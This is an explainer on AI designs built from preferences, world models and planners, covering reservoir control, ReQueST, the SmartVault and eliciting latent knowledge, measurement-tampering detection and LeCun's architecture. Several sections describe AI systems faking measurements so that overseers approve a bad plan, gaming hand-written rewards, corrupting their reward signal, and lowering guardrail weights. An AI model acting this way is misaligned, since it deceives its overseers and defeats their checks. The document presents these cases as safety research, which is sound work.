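# AI architectures in which people state preferences, a world model predicts outcomes and a planner proposes actions

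## How the design divides the work

Several proposals for safe advanced AI divide decision-making among separate parts. People state what they want or will not accept. A *world model*, written by hand or learned from data, predicts what each course of action would lead to in a given situation. A *planner* searches for a course of action whose predicted results fit what people stated. Control engineers have built machines this way for decades, notably for chemical plants and oil refineries. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and David Dalrymple (who goes by "davidad") and the engineer Eric Drexler have each proposed quite different versions of this design for far more capable AI, hoping to keep it safe and under human direction.

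Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and networks that output predictions and actions together. Planning needs a model that predicts what will happen if a given action is taken. A model trained only on videos to predict the next frame averages over whatever the people in them did, which, as Zhu points out, limits its use for choosing actions.

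### The planning loop

The world model is a *transition model*, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that the world's next state will be $s'$ if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a reservoir, the state $s$ on a given day might include the water level, the wetness of the ground and the date, and $a$ might be the amount of water the operators release that day.

A plan is a list of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ for the next $H$ steps. The model works through the list one step at a time, and each predicted state becomes the starting point of the next prediction. The result is a *trajectory*, $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions over time. One plan can lead to many trajectories (it may rain or it may not), and the probability of any one of them is the product of its steps:

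$$P(\tau \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

People's preferences enter as a score, $U(\tau)$, which is higher the better they like the trajectory. The planner looks for the plan with the highest expected score, that is, the average of $U$ over the possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{best plan} = \arg\max_{a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}} \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,[\,U(\tau)\,]$$

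In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, $U$ is usually a sum of rewards, one for each step. A score over whole trajectories is more general because it can, for example, penalise two bad weeks in a row without penalising a single bad week.

The system runs as a loop. On Monday the planner proposes several release schedules for the next two weeks, the model predicts what each would lead to, the planner scores the predictions and picks the best schedule, and the operators carry out only Monday's release. On Tuesday they read the gauge, and the planner starts again from the actual water level. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. Replanning keeps prediction errors from accumulating because each new observation corrects the model's estimate of the current state. But it can't undo an irreversible action, such as a release on Monday that floods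 the town.

With ten possible releases a day, there are 10<sup>14</sup> possible two-week schedules, far too many to score one by one. Planners commonly start with a batch of random action sequences, run each through the world model, keep the few that score best, generate a new batch similar to those, and repeat the process several times. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) adapt this method for simulated robots in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. A system can also search in advance by practising inside the world model until it has learned a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, which it then follows.

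### Scores and limits: a town and its reservoir

Suppose a town must choose among three schedules for releasing water over the winter. Holding more water back is worth more to farmers and households but leaves less room for storm water. Plan A is worth 100 and carries a 1% risk of flood, plan B is worth 130 with a 5% risk, and plan C is worth 90 with a 0.2% risk. A flood subtracts 1,000 from a plan's score, so the expected score of A is 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 90. The table shows the scores for B and C, along with two mistaken versions of the same calculation.

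| Plan | Worth | Flood risk | Expected score | Score if people put the flood cost at 500 | Score if the model puts B's risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1% | **90** | 95 | 90 |
| B | 130 | 5% | 80 | **105** | **120** |
| C | 90 | 0.2% | 88 | 89 | 88 |

With the right numbers A wins, narrowly. But the townspeople may not want to trade floods against water at any price. They can state a limit instead, such as "the probability of flood must be at most 0.5%", and let the score decide only among the plans that respect it:

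$$\max_{\text{plan}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,[\,U(\tau)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{flood} \mid \text{plan}) \le 0.005$$

Now only C qualifies, so it wins. On score alone, C would beat A only if a flood were weighted at more than 1,250, so the limit leads the town to act as though floods were worse than it had rated them. That may be a mistake, or it may be what people meant all along but found hard to express as a number.

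Such limits are usually modeled with a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a reward and a separate cost, and the expected total cost must stay under a threshold $d$. If the cost is 1 when a flood happens and 0 otherwise, and the count stops at the first flood, the expected total is the flood probability. The basic version of the planner discards every action sequence whose predicted cost is over the threshold and takes the best of the rest. Sometimes none are left, as would happen here with a limit of 0.1%, so the designer has to decide in advance what the system does then. The system that Latyshev and colleagues built falls back on actions from a cautious policy that they train alongside the model.

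Another advantage of limits is that a planner can meet them and stop, whereas it can always look for a slightly higher score. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want safety requirements to work this way, so that a system that has fully satisfied them is under no pressure to optimize further.

In practice, water managers use both forms. The Dutch Delta Programme sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the yearly probability of drowning for anyone living behind a dike in the Netherlands. According to Westerhof (2019), the standards for most of the country's flood defences are also based on a comparison of flood damage with the cost of preventing it.

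Sonoma Water, a county water agency in California, has a planning tool for Lake Mendocino that is much like the town's. *Section 2.7 Reservoir Management Tools*, from the San Diego weather research centre CW3E, describes how it works. The tool takes 61 forecasts of the water flowing into the lake over the next 15 days, simulates each, and counts how many would push the lake over a storage threshold. It then sets releases to keep that share under a "risk tolerance curve", which gives the acceptable risk for each day ahead. To choose the curve, the developers tested 1,773 candidates on the records of 1985 to 2010. They scored each on how much water was in the lake by 10 May, how much that amount varied from year to year, and how much flooding occurred downstream. Operators had told them of a strong aversion to any release over the emergency spillway, so the developers gave a curve a score of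 zero if its simulation contained one. Many candidates scored zero, and the two best curves allowed no risk for the first four days. A score can therefore include a hard limit, but the developers had to ask the operators to learn that this one was needed.

The tool is only advisory. Sonoma Water uses it to draw up recommendations, which water managers at the US Army Corps of Engineers consider. According to a summary by RRFC, the local flood control district, the draft assessment for the dam's new operating manual relies on a single five-day forecast instead of the 61 and leaves the Corps's operators in full control.

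The last two columns of the table show two errors that would lead the town to choose B, the worst of the three schedules, with a true expected score of 80. If people put the cost of a flood at 500 when it is really 1,000, B scores highest, with 105. If people get the cost right but the model puts B's flood risk at 1% when it is really 5%, B again scores highest, with 120. Smaller errors can have the same effect, because B overtakes A once the stated cost falls below 750 or B's predicted flood risk falls below 4%.

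The 0.5% limit would have blocked B in both cases, but it depends on the model as much as the score does. If the model put B's risk at 0.4%, B would pass the limit and win with a score of 126. People can also misstate the limit. With a misplaced decimal point, 0.5% becomes 5%, and all three plans would pass.

Errors can enter at other points, such as a faulty gauge or a jammed gate. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) traces errors through six stages, from the data to the updates a system makes after acting, and concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety. But misstated preferences and mistaken predictions are the two weak points of every proposal that follows. The example has only three plans, whereas a planner that searches millions will tend to find the ones whose risk the model understates, a problem researchers call *model exploitation*. When no one can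 justify a single probability, such as 1%, some designs, including davidad's Open Agency Architecture, use a set of probability distributions (a *credal set*) and plan for the worst of them.

### One network instead of three parts

The main alternative is to train a single neural network end to end, so that it takes in observations and outputs actions. The town could train one on decades of decisions by its best reservoir operators. If the network opened the gates early one November, the reason might be that it had in effect predicted heavy rain, or that its training had given floods a lot of weight. No entry in the network corresponds to the 5% or the 1,000, so the townspeople cannot look up either number. If they later think the figure for a flood should be 2,000, they have to retrain the network.

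When the world model and the score are separate, people can change the planner's task by changing one number. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They trained one planning method and five methods that learn policies directly, all on recordings of a dot moving around simple rooms and mazes. They then switched the planner's task from reaching a spot to fleeing a pursuer by flipping the sign of the score, without retraining anything. Four of the other five methods could not be used for the new task, and the fifth did worse than the planner. The planner was also the only method that reliably solved mazes with layouts that were not in its training data. But where good recordings were plentiful, it reached its goal in about 80% of trials, against 86% to 100% for the others, and it ran about 100 times slower. It is unknown whether these findings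 carry over to robots, let alone to anything larger.

A system can have both a learned model and a search without dividing the work cleanly, as MuZero, the best-known system of this type, shows. DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero was given the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and used them to search ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which had to learn its own model. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part takes the hidden state and a candidate move and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third uses the hidden state to estimate which moves are promising and how well the game is likely to go. A tree search uses all three parts to look ahead, with 800 simulations per search in the board games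 and 50 in Atari video games. MuZero matched AlphaZero without being given the rules and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

MuZero has a world model and a planner but no separate place for preferences. DeepMind trained all the parts together to predict rewards, good moves and final results, and did not require the hidden state to match the real state of the game. As a result, nobody can read a predicted chess position from the hidden state. People also couldn't simply swap in a new goal, because the hidden state need only carry the information that mattered for the old one. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found a related weakness on two small control problems and the Atari game Breakout: the model's predictions grew less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had gathered the training data. MuZero still works because its search favours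 familiar moves, but a new goal would tend to require unfamiliar ones.

The contrast is also less sharp because end-to-end networks can contain predictions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network with no explicit world model that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They used simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity to read which way it was going to push each box, watch it drop routes that would not work, and alter its plan and so its behavior. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a proof that any agent able to handle a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also gives a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's policy.

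These results weaken the claim that end-to-end systems are unreadable in principle, but in practice someone still has to extract the predictions. Bush and colleagues worked with a board of 64 squares and had to guess beforehand which concepts to look for. The procedure in the proof yields a transition model but not the agent's goals.

### Why people propose such designs

If the preferences are separate from the rest of the system, people can read, debate and change them without altering anything else. Separate predictions let someone check a plan before anyone acts on it, even without understanding how the planner produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about how the world works, any of which could be false, and that a world model at least lets people examine those beliefs.

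## ReQueST and the SmartVault: people judge predicted futures

The townspeople in the reservoir example had to assign a number to how bad a flood would be. It is often easier to show people what would happen and ask whether they like it. The ReQueST experiment and the SmartVault thought experiment both take this approach. A learned world model generates possible futures, people rate them, and a planner uses the ratings to choose actions.

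### ReQueST

A system that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give the examples of driving a mobile robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. With this method, the system makes its mistakes only in a simulator it has learned from data, and a person says which simulated behaviours are bad.

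The system starts with recordings of behavior. The behavior doesn't have to be good, and in the original experiments it came from random exploration. From these recordings, the system learns a generative model of what starting situations look like and how each action changes the state. It can use this model to produce whole trajectories that never took place.

Most random trajectories would waste the person's time, so the system searches for ones worth asking about. It looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

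$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the generative model assigns to the trajectory, and $J(\tau)$ estimates how much a label on it would teach the system. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of being unrealistic. With a high $\lambda$ the person sees ordinary behavior, and with a low one they see odd situations that might never come up. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$:

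- **High predicted reward.** If the system wrongly rates something bad as good, a planner would head straight for it, so a person should see it first.
- **Low predicted reward.** This brings up dangerous situations, which ordinary recordings may hardly contain.
- **Uncertainty.** The system trains several reward models and picks a trajectory on which they disagree.
- **Novelty.** The trajectory should differ from those the person has already labelled, whatever its predicted reward.

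The person marks states as good, unsafe or neutral. The system trains a reward model to predict these labels, then uses the improved model to generate new trajectories for the person to label. The reward model serves as the score $U$ in the planning loop. Once it is good enough, a planner uses it with the world model to choose actions in the real environment.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple 2D navigation task and an image-based car racing game. Its reward models performed significantly better than those learned by methods adapted from earlier work when the starting positions were unlike those in training, but had no advantage when the test situations resembled the training situations. That makes sense, since invented trajectories help only if they cover something that ordinary ones leave out. The larger gap in the evidence is that no people took part, because all the labels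 came from a program that already had the true rewards.

### The same method with human raters

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the program with people. Their agent sees a small 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the "cliff edge" version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off.

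Twenty paid contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere, look at everything from many angles, and not fall off. Their 15,000 recordings, each up to about 15 seconds long, were used to train a world model that predicts video frames. A contractor then watched 500 short clips the model had generated from random actions. The contractor used the mouse to draw a curve under each clip, rising as the agent approached an apple and dropping to the minimum when it got close to the edge. These curves were used to train a first reward model. For a second round, the system generated 200 clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward, and a contractor sketched curves for those too. In total, people spent 160 hours exploring the arena and 10 hours sketching curves.

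The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. R2D2, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error without a world model, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them contractors slipping off the edge while making recordings. Rahtz and colleagues repeated the process without the recordings that contained falls, and the final agent was about as safe as before. So the system could learn to avoid the edge without any recording of a fall, as long as people marked getting close to it as bad.

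In the "dangerous blocks" version, the environment communicates rewards through the distance between two red blocks, so an agent that pushes them apart corrupts its own reward signal. R2D2 pushed them apart and ate almost no apples. ReQueST was the only method that managed the task. Part of this advantage came from its design, because its planner takes scores from the reward model and moving the blocks wouldn't raise them. ReQueST only had to avoid bumping into the blocks on the way to the apples, and the contractors had instructions to give the lowest score whenever the agent came close to one.

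The experiment also shows how errors in one part can spread to another. The contractors rated the world model's pictures, which were often poor. Apples appeared and disappeared, and in long sequences the scene sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to draw a zero when they couldn't tell what was happening, and to ignore half-visible apples. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that most of the reward model's mistakes came from these blurry predictions. If so, more hours of rating would not have helped much. Consistent with this, the agent stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches.

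A different failure came from a rule that the researchers wrote by hand. Since the curves rewarded being near an apple, the best plan would have been to walk up to one and stand there. To prevent this, they added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats an apple and it disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, turning back and repeating.

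A learned simulator should also let people watch the finished agent before deploying it, but Rahtz and colleagues found that their world model did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the arena closely enough. They therefore chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena itself, which they point out would not be an option in the real world.

### Feedback on the world model itself

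Video prediction has improved a great deal since then, and some recent work uses human feedback to correct the world model by asking people whether a predicted future could happen. *RENEW* (2026) explains why with the example of a maze where the world model wrongly lets an agent teleport through walls. People asked which of two trajectories they prefer may well choose the one with the teleporting, because it reaches the goal sooner, and their rating then rewards the planner for using the error. If they are asked instead which trajectory is more plausible, they will reject the teleporting one because walls are solid.

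The method adapts a standard formula for learning from comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. Normally the formula turns the difference between two trajectories' rewards into the probability that a person prefers one of them. *RENEW* replaces the rewards with $\ell(\tau)$, the log-likelihood of each trajectory under the world model:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\ell(\tau_1)}}{e^{\ell(\tau_1)} + e^{\ell(\tau_2)}}$$

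Training on people's answers raises the probability the model gives to trajectories they find plausible and lowers the probability of the others. It needs no further data from the environment, but it can only correct errors that people notice. Anyone can see that teleporting is wrong, but no one can tell from a simulated winter in which the reservoir doesn't flood whether the model puts the risk of a flood at 1% or 5%.

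Another extension is to ask people for their reasons. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), as its title indicates, combines people's preferences with their justifications. This could help with the maze, where people could make the same choice because "it got there sooner" or because "it didn't hit anything".

Other researchers use an AI instead of people to judge predicted futures. In *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (2026), an AI evaluator compares pairs of videos that a robot's world model has predicted. It receives the instruction, the opening image and eight frames from each video, and judges which video gets further with the task. In the version that combines two training signals, these judgments make up a quarter of the total, and the rest measures how closely the predicted video matches a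 recording of what really happened. The recordings are a useful safeguard, because a model trained only on the evaluator's judgments could learn to predict success whether or not it would occur. But they only cover actions that some robot has already taken.

### The SmartVault

ReQueST depends on people recognizing an unsafe state when they see one. Rahtz and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for present tasks, but they warn that future systems may tamper in ways people cannot recognize. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had just explored that possibility through a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

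The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it well, so an AI system does. A learned model predicts the camera footage that would follow a possible sequence of actions, given the footage so far. People say whether they approve of examples of this predicted footage. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and a planner searches for the actions with the best predicted judgment. ReQueST uses more or less the same design.

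People can follow some of the action sequences, but many are too complicated. One of these might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would still appear to show the diamond on its pedestal, so people would approve the plan and the planner would carry it out.

This failure differs from both of the errors that led the town to choose the wrong reservoir schedule. The people are right that they want the diamond to stay in the vault, and the predictor is right about how the footage will look. But people care about the state of the vault, $s$, and rate only the footage, $o$. If guarding the diamond and faking its presence lead to the same footage, they must get the same rating. A planner may even favour the fake. If the best plan for guarding the diamond stops 95% of robberies, while a picture in front of the camera produces the right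 footage 99.9% of the time, the picture will score higher on footage alone.

More ratings don't help, because they only teach the system more exactly how people react to footage. Closer attention helps if the fake has a visible flaw, and more cameras help if the planner can't find a way around all of them. Christiano and colleagues favour both but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat them. They also consider it unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

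### Asking the predictor

Christiano and colleagues would rather use information the predictor already has. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber swaps the real one for a fake, the predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its internal calculations. It therefore contains the information that the real diamond is gone. The problem of extracting such information is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

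The obvious approach is to attach an extra output, the *reporter*, to the predictor's internal calculations and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The training examples would be cases that people understand, perhaps because a weak AI is operating the vault and any tampering is easy to spot. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in cases that people don't understand.

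Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and translates it into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each position in space, the direct translator searches those positions for the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

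| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber swaps it for a perfect fake | Diamond | **No** | **Yes** |

The first two rows can't distinguish the two in training. Only the third row could, but people can't supply the right answer there because they would wrongly say "yes" themselves. If the training examples include this mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better.

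One proposed fix is to collect correct answers for harder cases. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, and training penalizes it.

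The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks all hundred. It answers every training question as well as the direct translator does. But if the planner later corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect in the camera's transistors that no person knows about, even the better observer would miss it, so the reporter would report that the diamond is safe.

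People could learn more physics with the help of AI assistants and then label those cases too. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process through which people come to understand it. The predictor would then still use knowledge that the people labeling its training examples lack. This is one reason to prefer a model that people can read from the start, as davidad does in his Open Agency Architecture, over one whose knowledge someone has to extract.

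Other proposals keep the same examples and try to make the human simulator harder to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. When the footage stays the same, the direct translator's answers can still change with the predictor's internal state, but the human simulator's can't. However, a reporter could use that internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person might believe after seeing the footage. Its answers would then vary more without being more accurate.

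A counterexample only has to be possible, so none of them shows that a real network would become a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but they keep the strict standard because a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They also thought some proposals were more promising than others, in particular penalizing a reporter for the computation it uses, since a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Experiments are needed to find out how likely real networks are to become human simulators.

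### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the SmartVault into a test for language models. One of its four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a "vault" holds a "diamond". A protector and a robber each carry out operations, and the program then measures how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether "Diamond" appears when they are printed. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other lines of code set the shine reading to full and print "Diamond" whatever the vault contains, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

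The researchers first train a model to predict the measurements, then try to turn it into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones. To do this, they may use a trusted set, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, in which they are sometimes wrong and the errors aren't labeled. They score the detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

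One of their techniques is to train a simple classifier to recognize, from the network's internal activity, tampering that has partly failed. If the shine is right but the hardness is wrong, for example, something odd has probably happened. They then apply the classifier to cases in which all the measurements agree. This did better than simple baselines on three of the four datasets: the vault, a set of stories about an AI system with a profit target, and a rather artificial one about edited texts. Four techniques beat the baselines on the vault programs, although the paper contradicts itself about how near they came to a detector trained on the true answers. The simple baselines did better than the new techniques on the fourth dataset, where the task is to tell whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests. This task is the nearest of the four to a problem that programmers already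 have.

In a post announcing the work, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers guess that tampering is the most important and tractable kind of ELK problem. A commenter objected that the post assumes several robust measurements of the outcome, which people could not construct for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. The objection seems right for a goal such as "the town is better off in twenty years". It has less force for diamonds, or for water levels, where a second gauge is cheap.

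Another approach is to look for signs that the network is working in an unusual way, instead of asking what it knows. The predictor's internal activity should differ from normal when the footage shows a diamond because of a fake rather than because the diamond is there. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two small language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one group of names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They then trained detectors on the models' normal activity, using easy questions with correct answers, and tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty mode on hard questions.

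The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on the model Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Both figures come from the easier version of the test, in which the detector can also use unlabelled examples of the situations it will face. The harder version, in which the detector has to catch the first anomaly it meets, matters more for a SmartVault. An earlier form of the test used just two names. The researchers suspected that detectors were partly picking up on the names instead of the faulty reasoning, and the task became harder when they added more names. A detector for the vault could make the same mistake by learning some feature of the training examples that happens to accompany tampering.

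Recent models show a similar gap between what they register and what they report, although in a different setting. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered text while 19 language models were writing it. All 19 assigned lower probabilities to the words that came next, so the change had registered, but almost none reported it. When a model did mention something odd, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing. This suggests that a network can have information that the model doesn't report, though it doesn't show that these models would fail to report a stolen diamond.

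Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to close the gap by telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator is. In one experiment, a language model judges whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition is correct. Training deliberately rewards it for agreeing with wrong answers, sometimes more than for rejecting them, and each prompt includes a label for how suggestible the evaluator is. In the test, the label was set to "not suggestible at all", a value that never occurred in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Six of the nine training runs worked well, but in the other three the model kept its original tendency to agree.

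The label is an instruction to answer as the model would for someone who can't be misled. What ARC calls a direct translator would follow it, but so would a human simulator that imitates a more careful person. The two give the same answers on one-digit addition, since a careful person gets the sums right. Experimenters could tell them apart only with a task where even the most careful person is wrong but the experimenters know the true answer, as they do with the vault programs.

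## LeCun's objective-driven architecture

ReQueST and the SmartVault both take the planner's goals from people's ratings. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, instead proposes that designers write the basic goals themselves and then lock them. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches a complete agent built around this idea, and he credits almost all of its ingredients to earlier work. His starting point is that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a machine learning by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to discover that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. He thinks the teenager learns faster because they already have a world model, learned mostly by watching.

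### The six modules

The *perception* module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, $s$. The *world model* fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions. The *actor* is the planner, which proposes those sequences. The *cost* module assigns each state a number that LeCun calls its energy, which is the score $U$ with the sign reversed. The actor searches for sequences that keep the energy low. A *short-term memory* stores past and predicted states and their costs. The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

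The cost has two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i \, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j \, TC_j(s)$$

The $IC_i$ are *intrinsic costs*, which designers build in and training never changes. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force, extreme heat, a low battery and the handling of dangerous tools. He also suggests a drive for curiosity and social drives, such as enjoying people's company and praise and finding their pain unpleasant. The $TC_j$ make up the *critic*, a trained network that estimates future intrinsic costs. To train it, the system takes a past state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the state.

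Because of the critic, the actor does not have to simulate the distant future. In the reservoir example, the world model might cover the next two weeks, and the critic would use the water level on the last day to estimate how much trouble to expect in August.

### One planning episode

Suppose a kitchen robot has to put a knife in a drawer while a child sits at the table. The perception module estimates where everything is, and the actor proposes the shortest path to the drawer. The world model predicts the states along that path, and in some of them the blade passes close to the child. The cost module gives the path 2 points for time and 40 for danger, for a total of 42.

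The actor then revises its proposal to lower the total cost. LeCun requires every module to be differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a slight change to each action would affect the total. It adjusts the path accordingly, has the world model predict the result, and repeats. After some rounds it might settle on a path around the far side of the table, with a cost of 5 for time and 0 for danger. The robot makes the first movement on that path, observes its surroundings again, and makes a new plan. The memory stores the states and costs so that the critic can learn from them.

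LeCun's planning method is model predictive control, as he acknowledges, except that the system learns the world model and part of the cost function. He calls it "Mode-2" and compares it with slow, deliberate human thought. It takes a lot of computation, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan for only one task at a time. So he adds a faster "Mode-1", in which a policy network learns to copy the planned actions and then chooses actions without planning.

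In Mode-1 the agent acts without consulting the world model or the cost. The built-in costs therefore protect the child only to the extent that the policy has learned to imitate plans that respected them. A policy trained on plans made in an empty kitchen may take the short path even when the child is there.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

An obvious way to train a world model on video is to have it predict the next frames pixel by pixel. LeCun objects that nobody can predict how the leaves on a tree will move or what ripples will form on a pond, and that a model wastes enormous resources by trying. His alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One encoder turns the part of the video already seen, $x$, into a list of numbers, $s_x$, called a representation. Another encoder does the same for what comes next, $y$. A predictor then tries to get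 from the first representation to the second, and training reduces its error:

$$E(x, y, z) = D\big(s_y, \; \text{Pred}(s_x, z)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the two representations are, and $z$ stands for whatever $x$ does not determine. If $x$ shows a car approaching a fork in the road, $z$ might be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. The representation of the next scene must include the car's position and speed but can omit the trees beside the road.

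If both encoders gave the same output for every video, the prediction error would be zero but the model would have learned nothing. Training therefore also has to push each representation to carry as much information about its video as possible. It has to limit the information in $z$ too, or the predictor could copy the answer from it. The learned representations are a compromise between keeping information and keeping only what is predictable.

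LeCun would stack several of these models in a hierarchy, called H-JEPA. The lower levels would predict details over short periods, and the higher levels would predict broad outcomes over long ones, much as a driver can predict the car's exact path for a few seconds but only its rough arrival time an hour ahead. A plan made at the top, such as "catch the train", would set goals for the level below.

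Discarding details is a safety risk because the model keeps what it can predict, which may not include what people care about. In the SmartVault, the difference between a diamond and a perfect fake has almost no effect on later footage, so training on that footage does little to make an encoder represent it. As a partial remedy, LeCun suggests training the model to predict quantities that designers already know are relevant. This would work for the water level in a reservoir, but it requires people to know in advance what matters and to have data on it.

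### Where people's wishes enter

People can influence this agent mainly by giving it a task, which the configurator translates into settings for the other modules, and by writing the intrinsic costs. In later talks LeCun has called the design "objective-driven AI" and distinguished the task objective from built-in *guardrail* objectives, which are meant to keep the agent safe whatever the task. In 2022, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* already listed violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the intrinsic costs.

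LeCun prefers to specify objectives rather than program behavior directly, because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. He also allows for a critic that infers experts' goals by watching them. But he writes that the intrinsic costs must stay immutable to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

The formula for the cost weakens this protection. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$, so it could reduce a guardrail's weight to almost nothing without altering the guardrail itself. Designers would have to prevent it from changing those weights as well. And because the agent adds the costs together, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail's cost, unless designers make that cost larger than any possible gain.

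### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

The world model is the most developed part of the design. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote at Meta, describes one trained in two stages. In the first, the researchers hid patches of video and trained a network to predict the representations of the missing parts, using more than a million hours of internet video and an encoder with up to a billion parameters. After this stage, the model, like others trained only on video, can't yet predict the effects of a robot's own actions.

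In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts. The predictor uses the current picture, the arm's position and a proposed movement to predict the representation of the next picture. They call this version V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

To give the arm a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns it into a representation $z_g$, and the planner looks for the movements whose predicted result, $\hat{z}$, comes closest:

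$$\text{best movements} = \arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \; \lVert \hat{z}(a_1, \dots, a_T) - z_g \rVert_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The planner searches by refining batches of random movements, as in the earlier work on simulated robots.

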